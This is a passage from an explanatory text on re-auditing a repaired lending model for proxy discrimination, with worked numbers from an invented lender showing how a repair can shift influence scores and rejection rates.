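After a model is repaired, the auditor should repeat the full component search with the same thresholds, because a repair can raise the influence of components it doesn't change. In the original three-feature score, a contribution with a variance of 1 would have an influence of 0.04. If a repair reduced the score's variance from 25 to 16, the same contribution would have an influence of about 0.06 and could become a proxy at a threshold of 0.05.

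The auditor should run the search on records that were not used to choose the repair. If the repair relied on guessed race, the auditor should test it on at least a small sample with self-reported race, because errors in the guesses can't be detected from the guesses alone.

The auditor should start from the same raw features as before the repair, so that a new encoding does not hide a proxy. When a repair relies on cancellation, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable and record the reasons.

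A refitted model also needs to be tested again for proxy use of other protected attributes. After the lender drops postcode, for instance, the model might put more weight on occupation and so become a stronger proxy for sex.

Finally, the auditor should compare the old and new models' accuracy within each group, and the groups' approval rates at the cut-off the lender will use. Keeping the old cut-off after a repair can change how many people the lender accepts. Averaging out the group in the invented lender's model produces scores of 2.5 and 6.5 instead of 0, 3, 4 and 7. With a cut-off of 5, the share of applicants the lender rejects would rise from a quarter to half.
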